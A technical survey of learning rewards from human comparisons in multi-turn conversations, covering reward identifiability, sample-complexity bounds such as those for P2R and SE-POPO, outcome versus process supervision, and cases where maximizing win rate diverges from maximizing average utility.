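A model trained with one group of users will also be used by others. If the new users say the same kinds of things but in different proportions, comparisons of whole conversations are still a good guide to what the model should do. They determine the total reward for each conversation (up to the constant), so the trainer can recompute the averages for the new users. Suppose half the users in training replied clearly to a question, but only a fifth of the new ones do. The value of asking falls from 1.5 to 0.6, so the chatbot should now answer without asking first. The reward with 2 points moved to the question gives the same figures.

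Demonstrations carry over to new users less well than comparisons do. Suppose half of an expert's users reply clearly when she asks a question, and a conversation in which she asks totals 3 points if the reply is clear and 0 if it is unclear. Changing the reward so that both outcomes total 1.5 leaves the average value of asking at 1.5, so the expert behaves the same and her demonstrations can't reveal the change. But with new users, only a fifth of whom reply clearly, asking is worth 0.6 under the original reward and 1.5 under the altered one. Comparisons of whole conversations would reveal the difference, because a judge would prefer the conversation with the clear reply under the original reward and have no preference under the altered one.

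Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change redistribution over next states. They prove that if a source of feedback is unaffected by redistribution, the learned reward can give any average to a reply wherever the users' response to that reply has changed. The result covers demonstrations from all three kinds of expert they study, but not noisy comparisons of whole conversations, which redistribution does affect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action. Even then, demonstrations in one fixed environment determine the reward only up to potential shaping, and they do not determine it for anything the expert's behaviour never brings about.

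Comparisons do not reveal the total reward for conversations that could not occur in training. Suppose 60% of the new users reply clearly to a question and the other 40% leave, which no user did in training. Asking is then worth 1.8 + 0.4w, where w is the total reward for a conversation that the user abandons. The chatbot should ask if w is above −2 and answer at once if it is below. Every value of w fits the training data equally well, so the value in the learned reward comes from how the algorithm generalises.

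Users can type anything, so a finite dataset contains only a tiny share of the conversations that could occur, and a reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Its estimates may be about as unreliable for a kind of reply that appeared twice in training as for one that never appeared.

### How much can the missing information cost?

Feedback either passes or fails Skalse and colleagues' test. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that feedback fails if a single candidate reward leads to a different policy, even when choosing the wrong policy would lose almost no reward. They also find the test's condition hard to check except in simple cases.

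Their alternative starts with the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the feedback. If a judge prefers a to b 88% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, the set contains the rewards that put a ahead by 2. If the trainer knows only that a is at least as good as b, the set contains every reward that doesn't put b ahead. Most algorithms pick one reward from the set arbitrarily and train on it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli would instead choose the policy π that minimises

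the maximum, over all r in the feasible set, of J*(r) − J(π; r),

where J(π; r) is the policy's average total with the users it will meet, and J*(r) is the best average that any policy could achieve.

In the example of users who leave, the trainer might be sure only that an abandoned conversation is worth between −4 and 3. Asking could then be worse than answering by up to 0.8 points or better by up to 2, so a chatbot that always asks risks losing 0.8, and one that never asks risks losing 2. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss asks about 71% of the time and risks losing 0.57. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, the trainer needs more data or has to accept weaker guarantees.

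The figure is only as reliable as the limits on w, which the trainer chooses rather than infers from the comparisons. Without a lower limit, asking could be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, so the method would recommend never asking. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, which is easy to assume in mathematics but harder to justify for a judge's opinion of a conversation. They defend planning for the worst case by arguing that the data identify a set of possible rewards but not how probable each one is. A trainer who could say that most users leave out of boredom rather than anger would have reason to prefer an average. Their algorithm also covers only a narrower problem, estimating how much better one policy is than another, and they tested it in a proof-of-concept experiment.

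### Asking the judge for more than a choice

A trainer can also narrow the feasible set of rewards by collecting richer labels. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that comparisons made under identical conditions don't uniquely identify the reward for each step. It adds labels for the reasons behind the judge's choice, and trains the reward model to predict both the choice and the reasons. But the model predicts the reasons from a summary of the whole clip, so a reason can indicate what the judge cared about without showing where in the clip it occurred.

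In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the judge give one of four labels: better, worse, equal or incomparable. Two trajectories are incomparable when each is better in some respect. Suppose one lesson scores 2 points higher than another on thoroughness and 2 points lower on brevity. If the judge's utility is the sum of the two scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the judge will prefer each lesson half the time, just as it would for two identical lessons.

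In Drago and colleagues' model, the probability of each label is proportional to the exponential of its score. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the differences on the two objectives, the score is (δ₁ + δ₂)/2 for "better" and the negative of that for "worse". The score for "equal" is constant, and the score for "incomparable" grows in proportion to |δ₁ − δ₂|. With one plausible choice of constants, the judge calls the conflicting pair incomparable 82% of the time. The judge calls identical lessons incomparable only 22% of the time, and "equal" is the most likely label for them.

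Even with the extra label, the data only partly determine the separate objectives. Enough suitable comparisons determine the sum of the objectives but not how strongly they conflict, because a judge who is sensitive to small conflicts gives the same labels as a less sensitive judge who faces large ones. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which is which, but with three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the same labels. The policy that is best for the sum can always be recovered. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones. This guarantee weakens with three objectives, and Drago and colleagues describe their identifiability results as vacuous beyond that. They illustrate the theory only on a small grid world.

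They also assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of known features. This limits how far points can move between turns, which the four labels can't do alone. Suppose a good answer is worth the same whether or not a question came before it. Then a trainer can compare a conversation that gives a good answer at once with one that asks a question first and gives an equally good answer, and the difference in reward is the value of the question. If the answer's value depends on what came before, the same difference could belong to either turn, and the trainer can't tell which from the comparison.

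## How can one verdict per pair teach which replies were good, and how many verdicts does it take?

A trainer can learn which replies are worth repeating from a large enough collection of verdicts, even though a single verdict on two whole conversations doesn't show which replies decided it. If every conversation has a utility and the trainer knows the link function, the trainer can convert the verdicts into numbers and use them as rewards for a reinforcement learning algorithm, which then looks for replies that lead to high total reward. The harder question is how many verdicts this takes, which depends on how evenly matched the conversations are and whether they include the replies that the best policy would give.

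### From verdicts to credit for a reply

The trainer can estimate the utility gap between two conversations by repeating the comparison and inverting the link function. If 73 of 100 judges prefer the first conversation, the estimated gap is 1, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.44. Four times as many verdicts would halve the margin.

The chatbot can answer a vague request immediately or ask a question first. In the earlier example, the verdicts imply that a good answer after a question scores 2 relative to an immediate answer, and a bad one scores −1. If 60% of users reply clearly, conversations that begin with a question average 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 above an immediate answer, so the chatbot should ask. The question gets credit, even though no judge assessed it by itself, because the many conversations that included it turned out better on average.

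The trainer has to invert the link before averaging. Averaging the raw verdicts gives a win rate, and the policy with the highest win rate doesn't always have the highest utility.

The averaging also cancels out random variation in the other turns, though slowly. In the earlier example, one reply is better than its rival by 1. If each pair consists of two five-turn conversations, one with each reply, a trainer needs about 100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With twenty-turn conversations, the trainer needs nearly 500. Real replies seldom recur word for word, so a reward model has to treat "What do you mean?" and "Could you say more?" as nearly the same reply and pool the evidence about them.

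Repeating a comparison only helps if the verdicts are independent. A person who reads the same pair twice will probably give the same answer, so the repeats have to come from different people, or from a language model that samples a new answer each time. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about an extension of their own method, in which a judge ranks many conversations at once. In theory, ranking a list with several copies of the same two conversations would give several verdicts on that pair, but they think a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently.

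### An interface between the judge and the learner

Wang and colleagues implement the conversion in a procedure called the Preference-to-Reward interface, or P2R, which sits between the judge and a reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm holds conversations and requests a reward for each one, as if rewards were available. P2R supplies the reward, querying the judge only when necessary. The trainer must choose a class of candidate reward functions beforehand, and the theory assumes that this class contains the true one. Each turn is worth between 0 and 1 point, so a conversation of H turns has a utility between 0 and H.

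1. Put every candidate reward function r in a set B, which will hold the candidates that are still possible.
2. Hold one conversation, τ₀, with randomly chosen replies. It serves as the standard in every later comparison.
3. When the learning algorithm submits a conversation τ, look it up, and return the stored label if there is one.
4. If there is none, compute r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every r in B. If the largest and smallest values differ by less than 2ε₀, a tolerance fixed in advance, return the value from any of these candidates and store it.
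5. If they differ by more, have the judge compare τ with τ₀ m times. Find the number x between −H and H for which σ(x) comes closest to the share of comparisons that τ won. This x is the label.
6. Remove from B every candidate that fits the labels from the judge badly, as measured by the sum of its squared errors on all the conversations judged so far. Return the label.

For example, a tutor can open a lesson with algebra or a drawing, and end it with a lecture or a quiz. Each candidate reward assigns a fixed number of points to each of these replies and scores a lesson by their sum. Suppose τ₀ is the lesson with algebra and a lecture, and the judge's verdicts put a drawing with a lecture 0.6 ahead of it and algebra with a quiz 0.3 ahead. Under every remaining candidate, a drawing with a quiz is then about 0.9 ahead, so P2R returns that label without consulting the judge. A lesson with ten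 such choices has 1,024 versions, but ten measured differences determine the utility of all of them relative to τ₀.

The guarantee, which Wang and colleagues call Theorem 4, concerns a learning algorithm that could find a nearly best policy from true rewards. With P2R in place of the rewards, it finds one from the same number of conversations. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the number of verdicts is at most

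d² / (α² g(ε)²).

- ε is the permitted shortfall: the policy's average utility must come within ε of the best possible.
- g(ε) is the largest error in the labels that the learning algorithm can tolerate and still achieve this. For a problem with a small, finite table of states and actions, an error of ε/(4H) is always tolerable.
- d is the eluder dimension of the candidate rewards. Roughly, it is the greatest number of conversations in a row on which candidates that fit all the earlier ones can still disagree substantially. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is close to the number of features.
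- α is the smallest slope of the link function for gaps between −H and H.

After m verdicts, the trainer knows the probability that τ wins to within an error proportional to 1/√m. Dividing this error by the slope gives the error in utility, so m has to grow with 1/α². Labels this accurate never remove the true reward from B. When P2R consults the judge, the candidates differ by at least 2ε₀, so one of them must be wrong by at least ε₀, and this can happen for at most d conversations. When P2R doesn't consult the judge, the candidates are close together and the true reward is one of them, so the label is close to the truth. The total is d conversations times m verdicts each. The second factor of d comes from m, because the errors in up to d labels have to stay small together.

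The number of verdicts therefore doesn't grow with the length of training. If a trainer sent every conversation to the judge, the number would grow, and training would have to pause for each verdict. Ordinary RLHF avoids the waiting by fitting a reward model beforehand. Wang and colleagues object that without a good existing dataset, collecting the conversations to fit that model is an exploration problem at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

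The algorithm that uses P2R must learn from a single number per conversation, but most standard algorithms expect a reward at every turn. Wang and colleagues use one of these standard algorithms in their result for small finite tables, so the judge there compares single replies in their states. For comparisons of whole trajectories, they use optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. This method keeps every model of the environment that explains the data well, plans as if the most favourable one were true, and corrects itself when the results are worse than predicted.

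They also give a version that builds the judge into this method. It compares each new conversation with the standard once and fits the reward to all the verdicts together, much as RLHF does. The number of verdicts needed then grows in proportion to d, rather than with d³ as in P2R with the same method, but it also depends on how hard the users' behaviour is to learn. P2R therefore repeats the same comparison many times for convenience, not because learning from trajectories requires it.

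### Lopsided comparisons teach little

The slope α can affect the bound more than any other term. If each turn in a five-turn conversation earns up to 1 point, two conversations' total scores can differ by 5. At that gap, the slope of the logistic curve is about 0.0066, so 1/α² is about 22,600. With ten features, an allowed shortfall of half a point and labels accurate to ε/(4H), the formula gives 3.6 billion verdicts, before multiplying by any constants.

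| Largest utility gap | Smallest slope α | 1/α² | Verdicts to measure that gap to within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 | 78 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 490 | 340 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 22,600 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 485 million | 340,000 |

The last column, calculated directly for 95% confidence, grows far more slowly than 1/α². Wang and colleagues' proof allows for as much random variation in a 99% win rate as in a 50% one, but a lopsided win rate varies less. For the logistic curve, accounting for this makes the number of verdicts needed proportional to 1/α. That number still grows exponentially with the gap, multiplying by about 2.7 for each extra point when gaps are large.

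P2R makes lopsided comparisons likely because it compares the policy's conversations with a conversation made of random replies. Once the policy is any good, its conversations win almost every time, so the verdicts hardly distinguish a good conversation from an excellent one. A different link function could soften the problem, but the trainer can't choose the link function, because it describes how real judges err. A trainer who doesn't know it, or whose judge never errs, may be unable to identify the best policy.

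A better opponent helps more. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies single replies under the Bradley–Terry model and lets the opponent improve along with the policy. In each stage of its algorithm, SE-POPO, one reply in every pair comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed opponent. The resulting policy becomes the opponent for the next stage.

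Even a poor opponent is useful for one stage. The best policy nearly always beats it, and after enough comparisons the trained policy wins almost as often, so its reward must be higher than the opponent's by at least some constant amount. The trained policy then becomes the next opponent. If R is the largest possible gap in reward, after about R stages the opponent is close enough to the best policy for comparisons to be informative again. This extends the trick of measuring a large gap between two conversations by comparing each with one halfway between them. The method also gives the policy a bonus for replies that might beat the opponent, to encourage it to try replies it knows little about.

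Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples grows as dR⁷/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in a linear model of the preference probabilities and R is the reward range. They describe this as the first bound for RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model that isn't exponential in the reward range. Earlier researchers had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable, and the result shows that it isn't. The bound is less useful for moderate ranges. At a range of 5, R⁷ is 78,125, which exceeds the 22,600 in the table. Ignoring constants, as the range increases, R⁷ drops below 1/α² at a point between 6 and 7.

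Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds and found modest gains. On held-out prompts, with the same automated judge as in training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for repeated rounds of DPO. A simpler experiment tests the choice of opponent more directly. After three rounds of DPO, the model beat the starting model 91.2% of the time if both replies in each training pair had come from the current policy, and 89.4% if one had always come from the starting model. Chen and colleagues report that the second model's rewards barely moved between the last two rounds, as their theory predicts, but their table gives that model the higher final average reward. They leave conversations of several turns to future work.

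A trainer can also avoid the exponential dependence on reward range by collecting ratings as well as choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds ratings to the pairs and proves a bound that depends on the smaller of two terms, only one of which is exponential in that range. This makes sense because a rating can separate "slightly better" from "far better" even when every judge would pick the same winner. But people's ratings are inconsistent.

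### What learning costs along the way

A company that trains a tutor on real students cares about the tutor's lessons during training as well as the final policy. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, measure how far the policies used during training fall short of the best one. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses two policies, holds one conversation with each, and receives one bit indicating which conversation the judge preferred. The regret for the round is the best policy's average score minus the mean of the two chosen policies' average scores.

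The score is a weighted sum of d known features of the whole trajectory, and the learner has to find the weights. The features needn't be sums over turns, so one of them could record whether the tutor ever repeated an explanation. If the learner knows how users respond, the total regret grows at most as

S · H · d · √T,

up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states. If it has to learn that too, the bound becomes

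(√d + H² + S) · √(dT) + √(S · A · T · H),

where A is the number of actions. In both cases the average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it by a factor of ten. One bit per round is therefore enough for the policies to approach the best one.

Learning may still be slow, because in a conversation S counts all possible dialogues. If a tutor and a student each had only ten things to say at each turn, 100 million different dialogues could precede the fifth turn. The slope of the link function also affects the speed, though these headline bounds omit it. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights, and the width of that set is proportional to 1/α.

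Learning from one rating at the end of each episode is a closely related problem. Pacchiano and colleagues cite 2021 work by Efroni and colleagues, whose learner receives a number for each trajectory, and by Chatterji and colleagues, whose learner receives a single bit. Dueling RL uses nearly the same statistical model as Chatterji and colleagues, but replaces one trajectory's features with the difference between two trajectories' features. Chatterji and colleagues' algorithm doesn't carry over directly, because it relies on feedback about each trajectory by itself, and a comparison shows only how one trajectory did relative to another.

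*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the table of states with a condition called coverability, which requires that a single mixture of data could cover what every candidate policy does. Under this condition, it gives an efficient algorithm for learning from one reward per trajectory and extends it to preferences with the same statistical efficiency. It also proves that feedback on every step can be exponentially more efficient than feedback on outcomes. For both results to hold, the problems with this exponential gap must fall outside the algorithm's conditions, so a trainer can't assume that feedback on outcomes will be enough whenever feedback on each step would be.

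### Learning from stored conversations

Often the learner has only existing conversations and can't hold new ones. It then matters whether those conversations contain the replies the best policy would give. Suppose the best tutor opens with a drawing in 90% of lessons, while the tutors in the dataset did so in 3%, a ratio of 30. The coverage coefficient C is the largest such ratio over all turns, states and replies, so a small C means good coverage. If the dataset never contains something the best policy does, C is infinite and the guarantees no longer hold. Wang and colleagues mention 2023 work by Zhan and co-workers on learning from a fixed set of comparisons, which also assumes good coverage.

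Feedback on whole trajectories seems to require much better coverage than feedback on single steps. Suppose that at each of twenty turns, the best policy always gives a reply that the dataset's policy gives half the time. Each reply is well covered, because the best policy is only twice as likely to give it, but the full sequence appears only once in about a million of the dataset's trajectories. For this reason, many researchers considered outcome supervision (one label at the end) fundamentally harder than process supervision (a label at every step), and invested heavily in step-by-step labels.

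Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard coverage conditions, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. The learner can work out the value of each reply from trajectories that contain it alongside other replies, so it doesn't need to see the whole winning sequence. Jia and colleagues suggest that if process supervision does better in experiments, the cause is probably the algorithms and not a lack of information in the outcomes.

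They also show how to turn outcomes into step-by-step rewards, if the trainer can continue a conversation from any point or check its result. The reward for a reply can be its advantage under any policy, which is how much the reply raises or lowers the average outcome if that policy writes the remaining replies. For example, a chatbot might ask a question half the time and answer at once the other half. If asking leads to an average total of 1.8 and answering at once leads to 1, the chatbot averages 1.4, so asking has an advantage of 0.4 and answering has one of −0.4. On average over users' answers, advantages differ from the original rewards only by potential shaping, so the best policy stays the same. This gives some theoretical support to methods that label replies by simulating the rest of the conversation.

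### The price of a single label

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) works out the size of the polynomial factor. In its setting, each stored trajectory has one label, which may be noisy but equals the total reward on average. The paper's algorithm, OPAC, alternates between two steps. First, it finds rewards for single turns whose sums predict the labels, together with consistent estimates of what each reply leads to. Among the estimates that fit, it prefers those that give the current policy the lowest value, which guards against overestimating replies that are rare in the data. Second, it makes the replies with higher estimated values more likely.

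OPAC comes within ε of the best policy with about H⁴C/ε² trajectories, and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴ in general. A rough calculation shows where the H⁴ comes from. To lose at most ε over H turns, the learner has to detect differences of about ε/H at a single turn. The labels lie between 0 and H, so their noise can be of order H. The number of samples needed to detect a difference is proportional to the square of the noise-to-difference ratio, which here is (H / (ε/H))² = H⁴/ε².

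Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of H³/ε² trajectories for learning from rewards at every step, and they conclude that learning from a single label requires H times as many. A lower bound for step-by-step rewards only shows that the increase is at most about a factor of H. Their hard example has no uncertainty about how the environment responds, and its coverage coefficient is at most 2, so they attribute the increase to compressing H rewards into one label. If the permitted shortfall is a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the formula gives 2,500C trajectories for five turns and 40,000C for twenty, ignoring constant factors.

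Ren and Xie adapt OPAC to comparisons by replacing the numerical labels with Bradley–Terry verdicts on pairs of stored trajectories, changing only the part that fits the reward. The error bound again scales as H²√(C/n), where n is now the number of pairs, but it is also multiplied by two constants that depend on the comparison model. They treat this model as fixed. If the judge stays equally sensitive to a point of reward as conversations get longer, the possible gaps in total reward between two conversations widen into the range where the logistic curve flattens, so H² may not capture the whole effect of length.

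Good coverage is also harder to assume in real conversations. Ren and Xie's hard example has a single state at each turn, so earlier replies don't affect the coverage of later ones. When the state is the dialogue so far, two conversations that differ in one early reply never share a state again. The ratio at the twentieth turn is then the product of the ratios at all twenty turns, so the twenty replies with a ratio of 2 give a C of about a million. This removes the distinction between covering steps and covering trajectories, on which the favourable results depend.

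A trainer can recover some of it by replacing a dialogue with a summary, such as what the student has understood so far, if the summary contains everything that matters later. Ren and Xie also note that a weaker condition could count only differences in coverage that the candidate reward and value functions can detect, which would help a reward model that treats similar dialogues alike. A KL penalty limits the ratios if the stored conversations came from the reference policy, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

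A summary may depend on things that nobody wrote down, such as whether the student is confused. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates such hidden states with an imperfect model of the user and then fits a reward to the judge's comparisons. They separate the error caused by too few comparisons from the error caused by the user model. More verdicts reduce only the first. If the model treats polite agreement as understanding, the learned reward will be wrong however many lessons the judge compares.

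### When success is all or nothing

All the favourable results for stored trajectories so far assume that a conversation's utility is a sum over its turns. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, so the outcome is a product of zeros and ones. Suppose each turn offers one right reply and one wrong reply, and the replies in the stored conversations were picked at random. On average, only one H-turn conversation in 2ᴴ succeeds. The rest are all labelled zero, whether they went wrong once or at every turn, so a failure gives almost no information about any single reply.

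With only one label per conversation, any algorithm may provably need a number of conversations proportional to 2ᴴ, where H is the number of turns, even though each right reply appears in half the data. For twenty turns, bringing the expected loss below one eighth, when success is worth 1, takes more than 262,000 conversations. With a label at each turn, a few dozen conversations would almost certainly show every right reply. Comparing pairs doesn't help if the judge looks only at success, because almost every pair consists of two failures.

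Turns can also combine in ways between a sum and a product. Ren and Xie show that learning takes only polynomially many trajectories under two conditions, along with some technical ones. Different rewards for single turns must produce noticeably different outcomes, and those differences must remain when the algorithm works backwards from the end of the trajectory to estimate the value of each reply. A sum meets the second condition perfectly. The theory requires the trainer to know how turns combine, which is plausible for a task with a formal test of success but much less so for a judge's opinion of a lesson.

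An all-or-nothing task may be easier to learn from a judge who reads the whole transcript than from a pass/fail test. When two attempts to repair a program fail, one may have found the fault and mishandled the last step, while the other searched the wrong file throughout. Both score zero on the test. A judge who prefers the first attempt provides some of the missing information about the earlier turns, but training will then reward what the judge values in a failed attempt as well as success.

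## When does winning more comparisons differ from earning more reward?

A policy can win most of its comparisons and still earn less reward on average, even if every conversation has a true utility and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. This can happen only when users answer unpredictably, so that the same policy leads to conversations of very different quality, and the link function is curved, so that a disastrous conversation lowers the probability of winning hardly more than a clearly worse one does.

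### A tutor who usually wins

Suppose tutor A always gives a lesson with utility u. Tutor B skips the revision and starts with hard problems. Four students in five enjoy the challenge, and their lessons have utility u + 1. The fifth gets lost and gives up, and that lesson has utility u − 10. Relative to A, B's average utility is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2,

but B's win rate against A is

0.8 × σ(1) + 0.2 × σ(−10) = 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.00005 ≈ 58.5%.

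A trainer who wants the highest average utility should choose A, and one who wants the highest win rate should choose B. B fails in a fifth of its lessons, so the failures can lower its win rate by at most 20 percentage points, however bad they are. The next table varies how bad a failed lesson is.

| Utility of B's failed lessons, relative to A's | Share of those comparisons that B loses | B's average utility, relative to A's | B's win rate |
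|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.3% | +0.2 | 59.4% |
| −4 | 98.2% | 0 | 58.8% |
| −10 | 99.995% | −1.2 | 58.5% |

B goes from being the better tutor to being much the worse one, while its win rate falls by less than one point.

### Cycles with a single consistent judge

Win rates can also form a cycle even when every conversation has a score. Munos and colleagues describe three policies, each with three equally likely outcomes: {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}. The judge always picks the higher number. The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings (2, 4 and 9 all beat 1, and 9 also beats 6 and 8). The second beats the third, and the third beats the first, also in five of nine. All three policies average 5, so a trainer who cares about average utility has no reason to prefer one over another.

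This cycle comes from the spread of outcomes, with one judge using one scale, whereas the earlier cycle among thorough, friendly and brief lessons came from three judges who disagreed. The cycle can also occur when the judge sometimes errs. If the numbers are utilities under the Bradley–Terry model, the three win rates are 50.3%, 53.0% and 53.0%, which still form a cycle.

A model that could choose its outcome would produce the 9 every time, but a tutor can't do this because the student's answers also affect how the lesson turns out.

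### When the two goals agree

The two goals pick the same policy if the model fully controls the outcome and there is no KL penalty. To see why, take any opponent π′. A finished conversation x beats it with probability

P(x ≻ π′) = the average of σ(u(x) − u(x′)) over the opponent's conversations x′.

Since σ is increasing, this probability is highest for the conversation with the highest utility, x\*. A policy's win rate is the average of P(x ≻ π′) over the conversations it produces, so no policy can do better against π′ than one that always produces x\*. That policy also has the highest average utility. Wang and colleagues state this result for environments that respond predictably, and Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove a version for single replies in *Preference learning made easy*. This is why the distinction matters much less when a model writes one reply and gets no response.

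They also agree if the link function is a straight line, σ(d) = ½ + c·d, over the gaps that actually occur. Averaging over both policies' conversations then gives

P(π ≻ π′) = ½ + c · (average utility of π − average utility of π′),

so the policy with the higher average wins more than half the time, however unpredictable the users are. Tasks with only two possible utilities, such as pass and fail, are covered by this case whatever the link, because a straight line fits the three possible gaps exactly. The logistic curve is also nearly straight for small gaps. If no two conversations differ by more than 1, it stays within 0.019 of the line ½ + d/4, and any policy that leads by more than 0.08 in average utility must win most of its comparisons. The two goals therefore come apart mainly when some conversations are far better or worse than others.

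### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, maximizing win rate and maximizing reward can lead to different policies even if the model controls everything. In the earlier formula for the best compromise, the probability of reply y is proportional to μ(y) · exp(u(y)/β). If the goal is the win rate against a fixed opponent π′, P(y ≻ π′) replaces u(y).

Suppose three replies have utilities 0, 3 and 10, and the reference policy, which is also the opponent, gives each one a third of the time. With a penalty of β = 5, the average-utility goal gives the best reply 72% of the time, the middle one 18% and the worst 10%. Under the win-rate goal, lowering β to about 0.28 also gives the best reply 72%, but the middle one gets 21% and the worst 7%. No single value of β makes all three shares match, because the link function shrinks the gap between 3 and 10 more than the gap between 0 and 3.

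Munos and colleagues give an example in which the policy that earns more reward loses more comparisons. Three replies have utilities of 0, 0.69 and 2.20, and a restriction forces the model to give the worst reply exactly twice as often as the best. Mixing those two replies yields an average utility of 0.73, which beats the 0.69 from always giving the middle reply. But the middle reply wins 50 of every 99 comparisons with the mixture. A strong KL penalty on the choice between the best and worst replies would have nearly the same effect as the restriction, because the model couldn't give the best reply without sometimes giving the worst.

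### The same verdicts can serve either goal

A trainer who knows the link function can use comparisons to maximize average utility instead of win rate. Zhang and Ranganath point out that under the Bradley–Terry model, average utility is a transformed win rate. The trainer only has to convert the preference probabilities back into utility gaps before averaging. For tutor B, this recovers the gaps of 1 and −10 and the average of −1.2.

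Measuring the −10 precisely would take a great many comparisons, but choosing between the tutors takes far fewer. A is better if B's failed lessons win fewer than 18 comparisons in a thousand, and about 170 losses in a row by those lessons would establish that at the usual 5% level.

If the link is unknown, the trainer may be unable to tell which policy has the higher average utility. Wang and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 2 with three outcomes, such as a good, an ordinary and a poor lesson. The judge prefers good to ordinary 70% of the time, ordinary to poor 80%, and good to poor 90.3%. Two different links fit these percentages exactly, each with different utilities for the three outcomes.

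| Link function | Good | Ordinary | Poor | 61% good, 39% poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 |
| ½ + d up to a gap of 0.3, about half as steep beyond it | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 |

Now suppose one opening always leads to an ordinary lesson, and another leads to a good lesson with probability 61% and a poor one with probability 39%. The safe opening is better under the logistic link, and the risky one is better under the other link. (The printed proof reverses the 61% and 39%, which makes the safe opening better under both links. The argument works with the probabilities given here.) Choosing the wrong opening would make very little difference here, because the two links are so similar and both rate the openings almost equally.

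The losses can be much larger when the judge never errs, as in Lemma 3. She always prefers a good lesson to an ordinary one and an ordinary lesson to a poor one. Utilities of 0.5, 0 and −1 for good, ordinary and poor lessons fit her verdicts, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. If the risky opening leads to a good or a poor lesson with equal probability, its average utility is −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second.

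The trainer always knows which policy wins more, because win rates can be calculated without knowing the link, but may not know whether that policy earns more reward on average. In the first example, the risky opening beats the safe one with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 50.5%, whichever link is right. In the second, each wins half the time.

### Training on win rates directly

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) worked out what a model learns if the trainer uses only the verdicts, without converting them to utilities.

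1. Start a group of K trajectories from the same state and let them run independently.
2. At chosen moments, compare every pair of trajectories still running on what happened from that moment to the end. The label is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.
3. Credit each action with the average of its trajectory's labels at that moment. If a group has five lessons, and the rest of one lesson after turn three beats three others and loses to one, the reply at that turn gets a credit of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.
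4. Make actions with positive credit more likely and the others less likely, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves at each update.

The judge compares the rest of each trajectory from a given moment, which gives more detailed feedback than one verdict on two whole conversations. But the trajectories may be in different states at that moment. For example, a lesson may go well after turn three only because the student was already ahead. Yu therefore trains a second network on the same comparisons to predict the winner from the states alone, and subtracts its prediction from the label. This reduces noise without changing the average update.

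For a single decision, the average update follows the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. Over several steps, Yu's Theorem 1 compares the method with an ordinary policy gradient, which weights each action by the total reward Gₜ that the trajectory earns from step t onwards. The comparison method replaces Gₜ with

cₜ · [P(G′ₜ < Gₜ) − P(G′ₜ > Gₜ)],

where G′ₜ is the same total for another trajectory still running, and cₜ is the probability that at least one such trajectory exists. The bracket can't fall below −1, so a catastrophe counts no more than any other certain loss. Each step improves its own chance of winning, and Yu notes that these improvements needn't add up to progress on any single overall objective.

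In deterministic environments, Yu proves that an optimal policy is stable under these updates, and that an improvement available on the policy's own path becomes more likely once the policy starts to try it. When outcomes are random, Proposition 3 shows that training can favour an action with a lower average reward. For example, suppose one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. Training moves towards the second action because it wins 90% of comparisons. A simulated test used five actions, one of which won 90% of comparisons but had a lower average reward. The comparison method chose the wrong action in all 20 runs.

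Numerical rewards didn't always prevent this mistake. GRPO, a popular algorithm that measures each reward relative to its group's average and divides by the group's spread, also failed in all 20 runs. A single very bad outcome increases the group's spread, so dividing by the spread largely cancels out how bad it was. A version without the division chose correctly every time.

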